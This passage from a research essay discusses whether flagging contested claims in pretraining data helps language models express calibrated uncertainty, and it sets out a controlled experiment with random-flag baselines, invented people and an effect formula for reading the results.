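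The clearest comparison of labels during training and at answer time comes from Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. Some models had trained on news articles labelled with the web address, country and continent, while others had trained on the same articles without labels. The researchers measured how often the preferred answer changed correctly when the country in the prompt changed:

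| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped a little, but both groups had the country label when they answered. Without it, the two prompts were identical, so no model could change its answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to use labels better, but not that they will express the right doubt without them.

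A developer could check the user's question against a list of contested claims and add a flag if it matches one. But a system that can find Maren's birthplace in the list could also fetch the register and the memoir, which would help the user more than a flag.

A tag before the document or beside the claim seems unlikely to teach good calibration by itself. Krasheninnikov's result makes it plausible that a tag would have some effect, but weaker recall and a habit of hedging are more likely than good calibration. Rewriting has a better chance because it puts the disagreement in the text that the model learns. Ahdritz and Kleiman are more optimistic about metadata in general and expect more capable models trained with it to become better at judging sources.

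### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would train several models on the same text, in the same order, with the same number of parameters. Only the flags would differ:

- One group would have no flags.
- One would have random flags, equal in number to the real ones and on articles of similar length, popularity and subject.
- One would have flags from edit histories.
- If the budget allowed, one would have flags chosen by specialists, to show whether a failure came from poor flags or from the model's inability to learn from them.

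Researchers should start with tags and rewritten claims, since these differ most in what the model must learn. The random condition for rewriting would need sentences of similar length that add no disagreement. All the models should finish training on plain text, as in MeCo.

The experiment needn't be very large. Gao and colleagues put the pretraining time for a 1.6-billion-parameter model at roughly 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Running each of the first three conditions three times would therefore take about 13,500 hours for one form of flag. The repeats matter because models trained in the same way can differ by chance.

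Wikipedia would need to make up a larger share of the training text than usual. It makes up 0.04% of Olmo 3's training data, and at that share a corpus of 160 billion tokens would contain about 64 million tokens from Wikipedia. If 1% of those were flagged, the models would train on about 640,000 flagged tokens, which may be too few to learn what a flag means.

Part of the training text should describe invented people, so that the researchers know the right answers. They could make 60% of flagged birthplaces and 98% of unflagged ones correct, then use other documents to reveal the true birthplaces of half the people. A calibrated model should be about 60% confident in the flagged birthplaces of the other half. This would solve the problem of missing answers only for invented disputes.

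The remaining questions should cover real claims that are contested, settled or changing. The settled claims should come from the same articles as the contested ones and be equally common in the training text. Otherwise, the models might only be reacting to controversial subjects or obscure facts. The researchers should also leave some contested claims unflagged, to see whether the models learn to recognise new disputes.

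Each model should answer every question many times without a flag, and a program should group the answers by meaning. A second round with flags would show whether the models learned to use them at all. The researchers should repeat both rounds after chat training, which often damages calibration.

Suppose the average confidence in the most common answer, without flags in the questions, looks like this:

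| Training | Contested claims | Settled claims | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Random flags | 84% | 89% | 80% |
| Edit-history flags | 70% | 89% | 79% |

The effect of a flag is the fall in confidence on contested claims minus the fall on settled ones:

effect = (C₀ − C₁) − (S₀ − S₁)

C and S are the average confidence on contested and settled claims, where 0 means training without flags and 1 means training with them. Here the edit-history flags have an effect of (85 − 70) − (90 − 89), or 14 points, and the random flags have no effect. If the effect varied by about 30 points between pairs of questions, 700 pairs would give a margin of error of about 2 points, not counting differences between training runs.

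A large effect would still not be enough, because lower confidence can mean ignorance. These results would help to tell the difference:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Confidence moves from Riga towards Tartu, and settled answers stay as accurate and confident as before | Strong evidence for flags |
| Confidence in flagged birthplaces of invented people comes close to 60% | The flag teaches a suitable amount of doubt |
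| Contested claims without flags also become less certain | The model has learned to recognise disputes |
| Random flags have the same effect | The edit history adds nothing |
| The effect appears only when the question includes a flag | The model has learned to respond to the tag, not to doubt the claim |
| Confidence falls equally on settled or changing facts | The model has become more cautious about everything |
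| Answers move from Riga to Berlin or Tallinn | The flag has made the model forget, without teaching it the disagreement |
| The model writes "disputed" more often, but still names Riga just as often | The flag has changed the wording only |
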